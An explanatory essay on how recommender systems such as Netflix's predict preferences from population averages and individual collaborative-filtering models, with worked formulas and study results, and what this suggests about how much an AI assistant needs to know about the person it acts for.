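# Population and individual preference models: what recommender systems teach about AI assistants

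## Two ways to predict what a person wants

A recommender system is software that predicts which items in a large catalogue a particular person will like and shows them those items. Online shops, music services and video platforms use them. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours members streamed on Netflix, and search accounted for the rest. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, face a related problem, because an assistant that drafts a letter or books a trip has to guess many things the person never mentioned.

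Netflix must recommend films to new members before they have watched anything. According to its help page, it asks them to pick a few titles they like, and anyone who skips that step starts with "a diverse and popular set of titles". Later viewing then overrides the first picks, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing.

A principal (the person an assistant acts for) might ask the assistant to book three days in Lisbon for a conference. The assistant has to choose a flight, a hotel and a price, none of which the request specifies. It can use what most travellers want, which is a short journey, a hotel near the venue and no landing in the middle of the night. It can also use what it has on record about this traveller, who may be vegetarian or may always stay an extra day to see a cousin.

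A population model predicts one person's preference from what people in general prefer. An individual model uses data about that person, and nearly always uses other people's data as well to interpret the little it has about that person.

### The table of ratings

In the vocabulary of the field, the person who receives recommendations is a user, and anything the system can suggest is an item. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Here is a very small one, with ratings from one to five stars:

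| | *Alien* | *Amélie* | *Heat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The task is to predict Ana's missing rating for *Heat*. A population model averages the film's two existing ratings and predicts 3.5. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's preferences from patterns in many people's ratings or behaviour. It gives more weight to Ben's rating, because his past ratings resemble Ana's, and predicts close to 5.

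Real rating tables are mostly empty. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the one that Netflix released for a public contest in 2006. It had 480,189 users and 17,770 films, or about 8.5 billion cells, but only some 100 million held a rating, so 98.8% of the table was empty. The ratings were also very unevenly spread. The average user had rated 209 films, but many had rated fewer than five, and five users had rated more than 10,000 each. Almost half of all users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings.

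Collaborative filtering needs no description of the items, while the alternative, content filtering, depends on one. For the radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) judge collaborative filtering to be generally more accurate, but it has no data to work with when a user or an item is new. Researchers call this the cold start problem, and the Netflix newcomer is an example of it.

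The cells can hold two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating that a person gives on purpose, such as four stars for *Heat*. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records without asking for a rating, such as buying a book or giving up on a film after ten minutes. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender from viewing records alone and ran into this problem. The television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and a shopper may buy something as a gift. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, so the records contain no clear dislikes. The amount of viewing can also mislead, because people watch a series they quite like every week and may watch the film they love most only once. Hu and colleagues therefore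 treat a large number as a sign that the person probably likes the item, but not as a measure of how much.

### Scoring a prediction

Two measures recur in this literature. Root mean squared error, or RMSE, gives the typical size of a rating forecast's error in stars:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (\text{forecast} - \text{actual rating})^2}$$

Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the person gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.67, and the square root of that is about 1.29. This is higher than the plain average error of 1.0 because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

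Hit rate suits a system that produces a short list. A researcher hides one item each user is known to have chosen, has the system recommend, say, ten items to each user, and counts how many users' lists include their hidden item. If three out of four do, the hit rate is 0.75. *Leveraging High-Dimensional Side Information for Top-N Recommendation* (2017) uses this definition and points out the drawback that a hit in tenth place counts as much as one in first. *Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content Based Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a looser rule, which counts a hit if any of the user's items is on the list. Hit rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same rule and list length.

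RMSE measures how well a system predicts people's ratings of things they have already picked, while hit rate measures how well it predicts what they will pick. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Both have a weakness when researchers compute them from old records, because people can only rate or choose what they came across. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that tests on past data don't predict the results of live experiments at Netflix as well as they would like.

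### From newsgroups to streaming

Recommender systems have faced the choice between one answer for everybody and one for each person since the field began. Tapestry's developers coined the term "collaborative filtering". Users of this early message-filtering system had to decide for themselves whose opinions to follow. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) automated that step for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards. The system compared readers' past ratings and predicted a separate score for each reader, assuming that people who agreed before would probably agree again. Resnick and colleagues acknowledged that a rival scheme, which computed a single score per article for all readers, would cope better with large numbers of users. In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for cutting the root mean squared error (RMSE) of its own system's predictions by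 10%, from 0.9525 to 0.8572, or about a tenth of a star. A team won the prize in July 2009.

By then Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming. With DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film at all. With streaming, Netflix could record what each member watched, when, on which device and for how long, and it began to rank films mostly by this behaviour. It later dropped the stars. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members had misunderstood them. Members were used to shopping and review sites, where stars feed a public average, but Netflix used stars to tailor each member's suggestions. In tests, replacing stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down raised rating activity by 200%.

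### How an assistant comes by its picture of what people want

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. That writing includes hotel reviews, complaints, advice columns and arguments about restaurants, so the model learns a good deal about what people tend to want, although nobody has yet trained it to act on that knowledge.

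Next, developers train the model on many people's judgements. Some people write example answers for it to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. They then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The reward model is usually shared, meaning it scores an answer the same way whoever is asking. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits this stage with making assistants usable but criticises it for making their behaviour uniform.

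Up to this point every user gets the same assistant. Information about the principal comes in afterwards, first of all in the request itself. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, a consumer overview, lists four further routes:

- memory, which carries things over from earlier conversations
- a standing instruction that the user writes once and that accompanies every chat
- a project folder with its own files and instructions
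- a connection to the user's mail, calendar or documents

Of these, memory has changed the most. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, respect preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and stay current, so that it stops treating a party as upcoming once the date has passed. The older system kept a list of saved facts, which went stale and sometimes contradicted each other. In June 2026 the company began rolling out a version that updates memories in the background from past chats and gives users a summary to check, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*.

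Memories of this sort are largely inferences. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log holds less of what a person said than of what a system inferred the person meant. This is the old distinction between explicit and implicit feedback, and inferred memories are ambiguous in the same way as implicit feedback. Someone who asks about nut-free desserts may have an allergy, or may be expecting a guest who has one.

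A more ambitious route is a personalized reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much one particular person would like them. Researchers have built several kinds, but the resources they require are an obstacle. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to gather enough data for every user, or to store a separate copy of the model, or even a small set of add-on weights, for each one.

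### Side by side

The parts of the two systems correspond fairly well:

| | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person served | User | Principal |
| What the system selects | An item from a catalogue | Any text or action |
| Population model | Popularity list | Shared default, from pretraining and a shared reward model |
| Individual model | User profile built from ratings and viewing | Memory, standing instructions, sometimes a personalized reward model |
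| Explicit feedback | Stars, thumbs | Instructions, corrections |
| Implicit feedback | Clicks, viewing time | Earlier conversations, connected files |
| Cold start | Popular titles | The default answer |

Guan and colleagues put the relation between the shared default and the individual in a formula:

$$\pi_s(y \mid c, h) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\pi_p(y \mid u, c, h)\right]$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the distribution of answers *y* that suits a person *u* in a context *c*, within limits *h* set by universal human values. The shared distribution $\pi_s$ is the average of these over all people. If 70% of travellers want the hotel by the venue and 30% want the one by the sea, the shared distribution splits 70 to 30. Knowing which kind of traveller is asking would show which hotel to recommend. The formula idealizes what training does, but it shows that an individual model could add the difference between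 the average and this person, which is zero where everyone wants the same thing.

### The question

Does an assistant need a full model of a person to carry out that person's wishes, or are general human priors (expectations about what people usually want) and a few local preferences enough?

A full model would let the assistant predict choices the principal has never discussed, such as whether to pay 80 euros to save two hours, or whether to accept a dinner invitation on the first evening. Local preferences are facts that bear on the task, such as being vegetarian, wanting an aisle seat, or spending no more than 150 euros a night. A principal can write these down in a minute and correct them when they change. A full model requires long records of someone's life, which creates privacy risks. Film ratings alone raised this problem for Netflix, which cancelled a planned second contest for fear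 of legal trouble after researchers argued that the supposedly anonymous data might identify some users.

Many models fall between these two, so it is easier to ask how much each further piece of data about a person improves predictions, and when the improvement tails off. Recommender systems are good evidence on this because researchers and companies have measured it. A researcher can compare how well a popularity list and an individual model predict the same hidden choices. Companies can also randomly assign members to different versions. Netflix runs such experiments for two to six months. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that its main ranking method works better with "a pretty healthy dose" of plain popularity mixed in.

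There are several reasons to doubt that the results transfer to assistants, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Netflix has thousands of films, but an assistant has endless possible answers, and Zollo and colleagues argue that no system could explore that range through its dealings with a single user. It would also have to learn from similar users, which makes population data more important for assistants than for recommenders. The assistant's population model also starts from a better position. GroupLens could predict nothing about an article that nobody had rated, whereas a language model can make some prediction about an obscure hotel from a written description.

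Mistakes matter more, however, when an assistant acts on a guess than when a recommender displays one. A Netflix homepage had about 40 rows in 2015, with up to 75 videos in each. One good suggestion on the first few screens was enough, because the member chose what to watch and could ignore the rest. An assistant that books a flight makes a single choice for the user, so it needs either a much better guess or a chance to ask.

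An assistant can ask its principal what they want, which recommenders rarely do, and the principal can answer in words. People can state a budget or a diet, but taste is harder to describe. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two film rankings that Netflix's methods computed for one of them, and he could not tell which was better for him. Assistants and recommenders also have different aims. Netflix tunes its recommendations to keep members watching and subscribing, which may or may not be what a member would ask for.

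Finally, people differ a great deal in which films they like, but not in how they want many errands done. Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. The simulated users disagreed more about the best answer to prompts containing words such as "imagine" or "poem" than to prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds for real users, anyone relying on film ratings will overestimate how much an assistant needs to know about a person to book them a train.

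## How far averages and popularity lists predict preferences

Film ratings may exaggerate how much people differ, but they are still the best data for measuring how well averages predict preferences. All entrants in the Netflix contest predicted the same hidden ratings, so the error of a plain average can be compared directly with that of the most elaborate model of individual preferences.

### The baseline predictor

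A film's average rating makes a reasonable forecast, but it ignores the fact that some people give stars more freely than others. The baseline predictor corrects for this by adding three numbers:

$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is the amount by which film *i* usually scores above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the amount by which user *u* usually rates above or below it. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) gives the example of Joe, who has not rated *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to score 0.5 stars above average and Joe tends to rate 0.3 stars below it, so his predicted rating is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

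The baseline predictor forecasts 3.9 for Joe whether he loves or hates romances. It includes only the main effects, which are how well a film is rated overall and how generously a user rates overall. It uses Joe's data only to learn how he uses the rating scale. The predictor is designed to leave out the interaction effect, the part of a rating that comes from the match between a person and a film, so that other methods can model it separately.

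For the contest, Koren let both numbers change over time. He gave each film a new value roughly every ten weeks, because a film's standing shifts slowly, for instance when one of its actors appears in something new. He let a user's generosity change daily, because the ratings a person gives in a single day tend to cluster around one value. The cause might be mood, the influence of ratings given a minute earlier, or a different member of the household using the account. He also accounted for the fact that some people use the whole scale and others keep to the middle. Where he had few ratings, he pulled his estimates towards zero, a technique known as shrinkage.

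### Averages in the Netflix contest

These are the errors of several forecasts on the hidden ratings Netflix used for its public leaderboard. The figures for the film average and the winning entry come from Feuerverger and colleagues.

| Forecast | RMSE (stars) |
|---|---|
| The overall average, for every film | 1.1296 |
| Each film's own average | 1.0540 |
| Main effects, changing over time | 0.9555 |
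| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
| Main effects plus the day's rating count | 0.9278 |
| The winning entry | 0.8554 |

Koren points out that main effects alone, with no information about anyone's taste, predicted ratings almost as accurately as Cinematch, the system Netflix was using commercially. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, the working version of Cinematch also used other information about customers, which reduced its error substantially, but Netflix left this information out when it computed the figure for the contest. Netflix's members were therefore getting more accurate predictions than the comparison suggests.

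The improvement from 0.9555 to 0.9278 came from accounting for how many films a user rated on the same day, which another team had noticed was useful. Someone who rates dozens of films at a sitting is usually working through titles seen long ago. Koren's theory is that memory then affects which films people rate. Those who loved a certain film would still name it among their favourites, while those who disliked it would have forgotten it and not rate it. A notoriously bad film would be rated only by the people who hated it. A high count would therefore help predict which opinions people report, even if their tastes haven't changed. Koren adds that most of the benefit disappears once a model includes interaction effects. If his theory is right, a recommender should remove the effect as noise.

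He also warns that a baseline predictor, however accurate, "cannot yield personalized recommendations on its own". Netflix can use one to predict that Joe will probably give *Titanic* about four stars, but not to pick out the films that suit Joe better than they suit other people.

### How much of a rating is personal

A forecast's squared error measures the variation it leaves unexplained. Forecasting the overall average every time explains none of the variation, so its squared error, 1.276 (1.1296 squared), is the total. Koren divided this total into three parts: 33% is explained by biases, meaning how films and raters behave in general, 10% by personalization, meaning individual taste, and 57% remains unexplained. On these figures, biases explain about three times as much of the variation as personalization.

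The published errors allow a finer breakdown. The shares below are arithmetic on those errors and not a calculation that Koren published.

| Added to the forecast | Squared error afterwards | Share of the total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Film averages | 1.111 | 13% |
| User generosity, and changes over time | 0.913 | 16% |
| The day's rating count | 0.861 | 4% |
| Everything in the winning entry | 0.732 | 10% |
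| Nothing further | 0.732 | 57% left over |

Koren's 33% includes the four points from the rating count. He reports that interaction effects can capture most of what the count captures, so those points could equally belong to personalization. Measured against the 0.9555 baseline, biases account for about 28% and personalization for about 14%, a ratio of two to one. Both splits are valid because the two explanations overlap, and the shared part counts toward whichever is added first.

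User generosity matters even more to the interpretation, because it improves the forecast of every rating but never changes which film comes first for a given user. Joe's 0.3 is subtracted from his predicted rating for *Titanic* and for every other film. A system choosing a film for Joe can therefore ignore it, just as an assistant choosing a hotel doesn't need to know whether the person it is choosing for is a harsh reviewer. If generosity is excluded, film averages remove about 13% of the variation and personalization removes 10% to 14%. So for choosing a film, what people in general think of it and what suits this person are about equally useful. The comparison is rough because the 16% in the table also includes some changes in the standing of films.

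A better model would not have explained the remaining 57%, because people are inconsistent and may rate the same film differently on another day. Feuerverger and colleagues note that this inconsistency sets a minimum error for any system, and they think the winning entry came close to the best possible result for these data. A system that knew more about people than their film ratings might do better.

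These figures probably understate how much tastes differ across the whole catalogue, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Someone who can't stand horror never rates any, so the table is missing the one-star ratings they would have given.

### Popularity lists

When the task is to produce a short list, the simplest population model is the popularity baseline, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. It has a good chance of success because people's choices are concentrated on a small share of the items. In the Netflix data, the 1,000 most-rated films made up less than 6% of the catalogue but received 62.5% of the ratings.

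In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) tested how well methods designed to reduce rating error produce recommendation lists. They found that a lower error (RMSE) often didn't produce a better list. A simple method with no personalization beat some common individual models and nearly matched some sophisticated ones. But they also found that a handful of very popular items could distort the results, and they advised researchers to choose test data that don't favour non-personalized methods. Their two new collaborative filtering methods did significantly better than all the others they tested.

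Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems* that the usual popularity baseline was weaker than it should be. They looked at how 12 conference papers and six software toolkits defined popularity, which was usually by counting all the ratings an item had received over the whole period of the data. Data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that researchers use heavily, covers 20 years, so an all-time list recommends old hits to everyone and can even recommend films that came out after a user's last visit.

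Ji and colleagues hid the last film that each user had rated and tested whether a list of ten films would include it. They tested 29,431 users whose last rating fell between 2010 and 2015. An all-time popularity list included the hidden film for 4.6% of users. A list of the films with the most ratings in the month before each user's last visit included it for 8.5%. The recent list is still the same for everyone who visits at the same time, so it uses no information about the individual.

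A hit rate of 0.085 means that the list of the month's most popular films missed the right one more than nine times out of ten. It still did far better than chance. MovieLens held over 13,000 films by 2010, so ten picked at random would have included the right one less than once in a thousand attempts.

The recent list worked best for the people who had rated the fewest films. When Ji and colleagues grouped users by number of ratings, accuracy was highest in the group with 20 to 34, which was also the largest, and fell as the number rose. They conclude that occasional users choose popular films, while enthusiasts follow their own interests. If so, a population model predicts best for the people on whom a system has the least data. But part of the pattern comes from the number of ratings itself. Ji and colleagues also measured how many of each person's films came from the 200 most popular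 at the time, and someone who rates far more than 200 films will start to run out of popular ones. Newcomers may also rate popular films simply because those are the ones they come across.

### Why old records favour popular items

That last possibility affects every test on past data. Suppose 1,000 people use a music service. Because of heavy promotion, 500 of them have heard song A, and 200 of those like it. Only 50 have heard song B, and 40 of those like it.

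A researcher now hides a fifth of the ratings at random to test which song to recommend. If the people who have heard each song are typical, a new listener has a 40% chance of liking A and an 80% chance of liking B, so B is the better choice. The popularity list puts A first because it has more likes. The test also favors A, with about 40 hidden likes to about eight for B, because the hidden ratings have the same bias as the visible ones.

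Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, worked out when this happens. If people are equally likely to rate an item whether or not they like it, the number of likes an item collects is proportional to a product:

$$\text{popularity}(i) \propto p(\text{liked} \mid i) \times p(\text{rated} \mid i)$$

For song A this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and for song B it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The second factor reflects how many people came across the song, not its appeal. The best single list for everyone here ranks items by the share of raters who liked them, but a list ranked by number of likes will score higher on an ordinary test.

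In the opposite case, people find things only because those things suit them, perhaps through a good search engine or friends who know them well. The chance that someone rates an item then depends only on whether they like it. Cañamares and Castells prove that no single list for everyone can then do better than the popularity list, and that the test measures the popularity list's quality correctly. Real data mix the two cases, and almost any result is possible.

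To find out what happens in practice, the researchers collected ratings without the bias. They drew about 1,000 tracks at random from the music service Deezer and recruited about 1,000 people online. Each person listened to about 100 randomly assigned tracks and said whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. Because everyone had to rate the tracks they were assigned, promotion gave no track an advantage.

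The researchers could then imitate an ordinary test by using only the ratings of tracks that people already knew. The popularity list did well in that test, as it does on MovieLens, but it did slightly worse than choosing tracks at random when they checked it against the complete ratings. Ranking by average rating was also unimpressive, but better than ranking by popularity. The bias also affected individual models. The researchers compared two versions of a method that finds users with similar tastes, and the one that leans towards popular items did better in the ordinary test but worse against the complete ratings.

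This experiment tested only music, using a random sample of mostly unfamiliar tracks, so it doesn't show that popularity lists are generally useless. When the researchers built the lists from all the ratings, with equal exposure for every track, both popularity and average rating clearly beat random choice and came close to the best that one list for everyone could achieve. This suggests that people's tastes overlap enough for population models to be useful, but counting choices gives a poor estimate of that overlap when some items have had far more exposure than others.

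The same reasoning explains a puzzling result from Cremonesi and colleagues. Ranking by popularity beat ranking by average rating, but did worse once they removed the few most popular items. Exposure was more even among the remaining items, so a count of ratings had less of an advantage.

Exposure can also lead to more exposure. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this in their 2006 Music Lab experiment, which Cañamares and Castells cite as evidence that chance helps determine what becomes popular. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so if popularity simply reflected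 quality, the same songs should have risen to the top in each.

The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. Visible counts also widened the gap between hits and failures, and the results became less predictable as the researchers made the counts more prominent. Popularity therefore gives some information about quality, especially at the extremes, but it also depends a good deal on luck in who came across which songs early on.

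Companies with far better data than download counts face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that the views and clicks that Netflix records combine the effects of a title's quality, how the site presented it, how large an audience it reached and how the recommender behaved. They try to separate these effects by estimating what people would have watched if a given title had been unavailable.

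The two criticisms of the popularity baseline imply opposite errors. Ji and colleagues show that researchers have often used a needlessly weak version of it, which makes individual models look better than they are. Cañamares and Castells show that ordinary tests understate the performance of individual models by giving popular items too much credit. The size of each error varies between data sets, so no simple correction will make an old test fair.

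### Simple methods and neural networks

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that each proposed a new neural-network recommender. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

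But nearly all the simple methods were individual models. Some matched users with similar histories or items with similar audiences, and others followed chains of links from a user to items, to other users, and then to more items. The study shows that complex individual models had little advantage over simple ones. The popularity list was also in the comparison and usually came last by a wide margin, so the study doesn't generally support the idea that averages do as well as individual models.

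These are hit rates for lists of ten on four sets of data:

| Data | Popularity list | Best simple individual model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike (research papers) | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The scores are much higher than the 0.085 that Ji and colleagues found because each method had to pick out the hidden item from about 100 others, which is easier than finding it in the whole catalogue. On MovieLens, the 2011 linear model scored 0.72, so it also beat the neural network.

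Epinions is the exception, because the popularity list beat every individual model there. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point out that choices were much more concentrated on Epinions than on CiteULike, with Gini indexes of 0.69 and 0.37. The index is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items receive nearly all the choices. Concentration can't be the whole explanation, though, because the index for the MovieLens data was about 0.79 and individual models won easily there. The Epinions data were also very sparse. An individual model can learn little from so few ratings per person, so it is sensible to recommend what is popular instead.

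The popularity list also roughly matched or beat one of the neural networks, which was designed for the cold start problem. This seems to be because the network was poor, since every simple individual model beat it too.

On film data, popularity lists predict preferences much less accurately than individual models do. On the Netflix ratings, the popularity list recovered about 8% of the hidden films in its first 20 suggestions, compared with 22% for the best simple individual model and 26% for the best neural one. Cañamares and Castells likewise found the popularity list about half as accurate as standard individual models on Netflix and MovieLens. The gap seems larger than the rating errors would suggest because thousands of films have similar averages, so even a little information about a person's taste can change which ten rank highest.

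### What Netflix would lose without personalization

All these tests used old records, but a live service can vary what it shows people and observe what they do. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used Netflix's data to estimate what would happen if the company replaced its current recommender with something simpler.

The difficulty is that Netflix recommends a title to the people most likely to watch it anyway. If they then watch it, the recommendation may have made no difference. The researchers built a model of how a member chooses one title, or nothing, on a given day. In simplified form, it gives each title a score:

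$$\text{appeal} = \text{match with this person} + \text{bonus for being recommended} + \text{chance}$$

The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn from the results, and the researchers used this randomness to separate the bonus from the match. Two similar members may see different titles, and the difference in what they watch shows the effect of the recommendation. The researchers fitted the model to the viewing of about two million American members over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available.

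They then simulated three replacements. One showed random titles. Another showed everyone the most-watched titles, except any they had already watched. The third used matrix factorization, the type of collaborative filtering Netflix relied on ten years earlier.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Popularity list | −12% | +42.5% |
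| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles dominate.

A popularity list would recover only four of the 16 points that separate random recommendations from Netflix's current system. Matrix factorization, which models individual preferences, would recover 12. The viewing data covered only five weeks, so the popularity list was not outdated like those Ji and colleagues criticized. Most of the homepage's effect on viewing therefore comes from personalization.

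Even if the homepage showed random recommendations, 84% of engagement would remain, and with a popularity list 88% would. Members could still search for what they want or use the unchanged row for continuing a series they have started. A principal who tells an assistant what to do resembles a member who searches. The request contains much of what the assistant needs to know, so a model of the person can only improve the choices that the request leaves open.

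These estimates depend on a model, because Netflix never actually gave two million people a popularity list. Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model with a five-week experiment in which eight groups of about a million members each saw more of one category, such as scripted series, and less of the others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes, but replacing the whole system would be a much larger change. The researchers think they have underestimated the losses, because members who kept seeing poor suggestions would stop trusting them. But they did not tune the matrix factorization method, and a better version might have lost less than 4%. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and Aridor was a paid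 contractor. Engagement is also a flawed measure of what people want, and the researchers make no precise claim that members are better off.

They also asked why people are much more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average member is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference is because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Only 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42% is because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. With matrix factorization, the three shares would be roughly equal.

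The model behind the 42% gives a title the same bonus whoever sees it, so the stronger response comes from how the bonus translates into probability. If a recommendation triples the odds of watching, a 1% chance rises to about 3%, and a 5% chance rises to nearly 14%. Both the 51% and the 42% therefore depend on knowing who already has some liking for the title.

Personalization helped moderately popular titles the most. The most popular titles appeal to so many people that a general recommendation works nearly as well, and the most obscure may appeal to too few for Netflix to identify those viewers. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) gives *Stranger Things* and *Emily in Paris* as examples of shows that need little extra promotion. Titles in between have a sizeable but particular audience, who may not find them without help. If the same holds for errands, data about a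 principal should help most with choices that divide people into large groups, such as whether to book a hotel by the sea or one by the conference venue, and less with choices on which nearly everyone agrees.

Sometimes one of these middling titles becomes a hit. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that if enough of the right people see it, they may start talking about it online and interest snowballs, but that this is rare and very hard to predict. *KPop Demon Hunters* had a small cinema release in June 2025 and later became the most popular film in Netflix's history. No popularity list could have recommended it at the start, and, as in Music Lab, its later success may have been partly luck.

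The researchers' own model of viewers also shows how much an individual model depends on data from other people. It calculates a member's current preferences from the titles they have watched, using rules learned from the viewing of all two million members, and stores no separate profile for anyone. When the researchers fitted it to only 1% of the members, its accuracy on the experimental test fell by nearly 60%, even though each remaining member's viewing history was as long as before.

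## How collaborative filtering builds an individual model from other people's data

Any system that uses collaborative filtering depends on other people's data, as Netflix's model of its viewers does. The oldest method shows why.

### Finding neighbours

Here is a larger version of the earlier ratings table, with two more films and one more person:

| | *Alien* | *Jaws* | *Amélie* | *Notting Hill* | *Heat* |
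|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*Heat* has an average rating of 3, so a population model predicts 3 for Ana. Each of the four people also averages exactly 3 on the first four films, so differences in how generously they rate don't affect this example.

A neighbour method first measures how closely each person's ratings agree with Ana's. The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. Ana's correlation is 0.95 with Ben, 0.32 with Dev and −0.90 with Carla. The method then takes the amount by which each of them rated *Heat* above or below 3, weights it by the correlation, and adds the result to Ana's average:

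$$3 + \frac{0.95 \times (+2) + 0.32 \times (-1) + (-0.90) \times (-1)}{0.95 + 0.32 + 0.90} \approx 4.1$$

Ben's high rating raises the predicted rating for Ana. Carla's low rating raises it too, because she and Ana usually disagree. GroupLens predicted readers' ratings of Usenet articles in much the same way.

Ana's ratings contain no opinion of *Heat*. The method uses them only to decide how much weight to give other people's opinions.

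The same idea works with films in place of people. To predict someone's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, a system can use that person's ratings of the film's neighbours, which are films that tend to get similar ratings. Koren and colleagues suggest that these might include war films, Spielberg films and Tom Hanks films. The prediction uses only the person's own ratings, but the system still needs everyone else's to identify the neighbours.

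### Matrix factorization

Neighbour methods have trouble with sparse tables. Two people may both love thrillers, but if they have never rated the same one, their ratings give no sign of it. Matrix factorization avoids this by describing every film and every user with a short list of numbers, called factors:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i \cdot p_u$$

The first three terms are the baseline predictor. The list $q_i$ records how much film *i* has of each factor, and $p_u$ records how much user *u* likes each factor. The dot means that the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to estimate the interaction effect.

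The baseline model predicted that Joe would give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, whatever he thought of romances. Suppose there are two factors, romance and spectacle, and *Titanic* scores 1.2 and 0.5 on them. Joe dislikes romance (−0.8) and quite likes spectacle (0.4). The interaction is 1.2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.76, which lowers his forecast to about 3.1. Mia is as strict a rater as Joe, so her baseline is also 3.9, but she likes both romance (0.5) and spectacle (0.2). Her interaction is +0.70, which raises her forecast to 4.6.

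Real systems use more factors, typically 20 to 100, and nobody chooses or names them in advance. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the most important factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones, such as *Armageddon*. Many later factors have no obvious meaning.

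To find the numbers, the system starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{known ratings}} \left(r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i \rVert^2 + \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + b_i^2 + b_u^2\right)$$

The first part is the squared error on the ratings people have given. The second is a penalty on large numbers, with strength λ. This penalty is a form of shrinkage. A user with few ratings gets a $p_u$ close to zero, so the forecast stays close to the baseline.

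One common way to do this is to go through the ratings one at a time. Suppose Joe gives *Titanic* two stars, about 1.14 below the system's forecast. The system moves each factor slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty, Joe's liking for romance drops from −0.80 to −0.94 and *Titanic*'s romance score rises from 1.20 to 1.29. These changes, along with similar ones to the spectacle scores, lower the forecast to about 2.8. The system repeats this many times for every rating.

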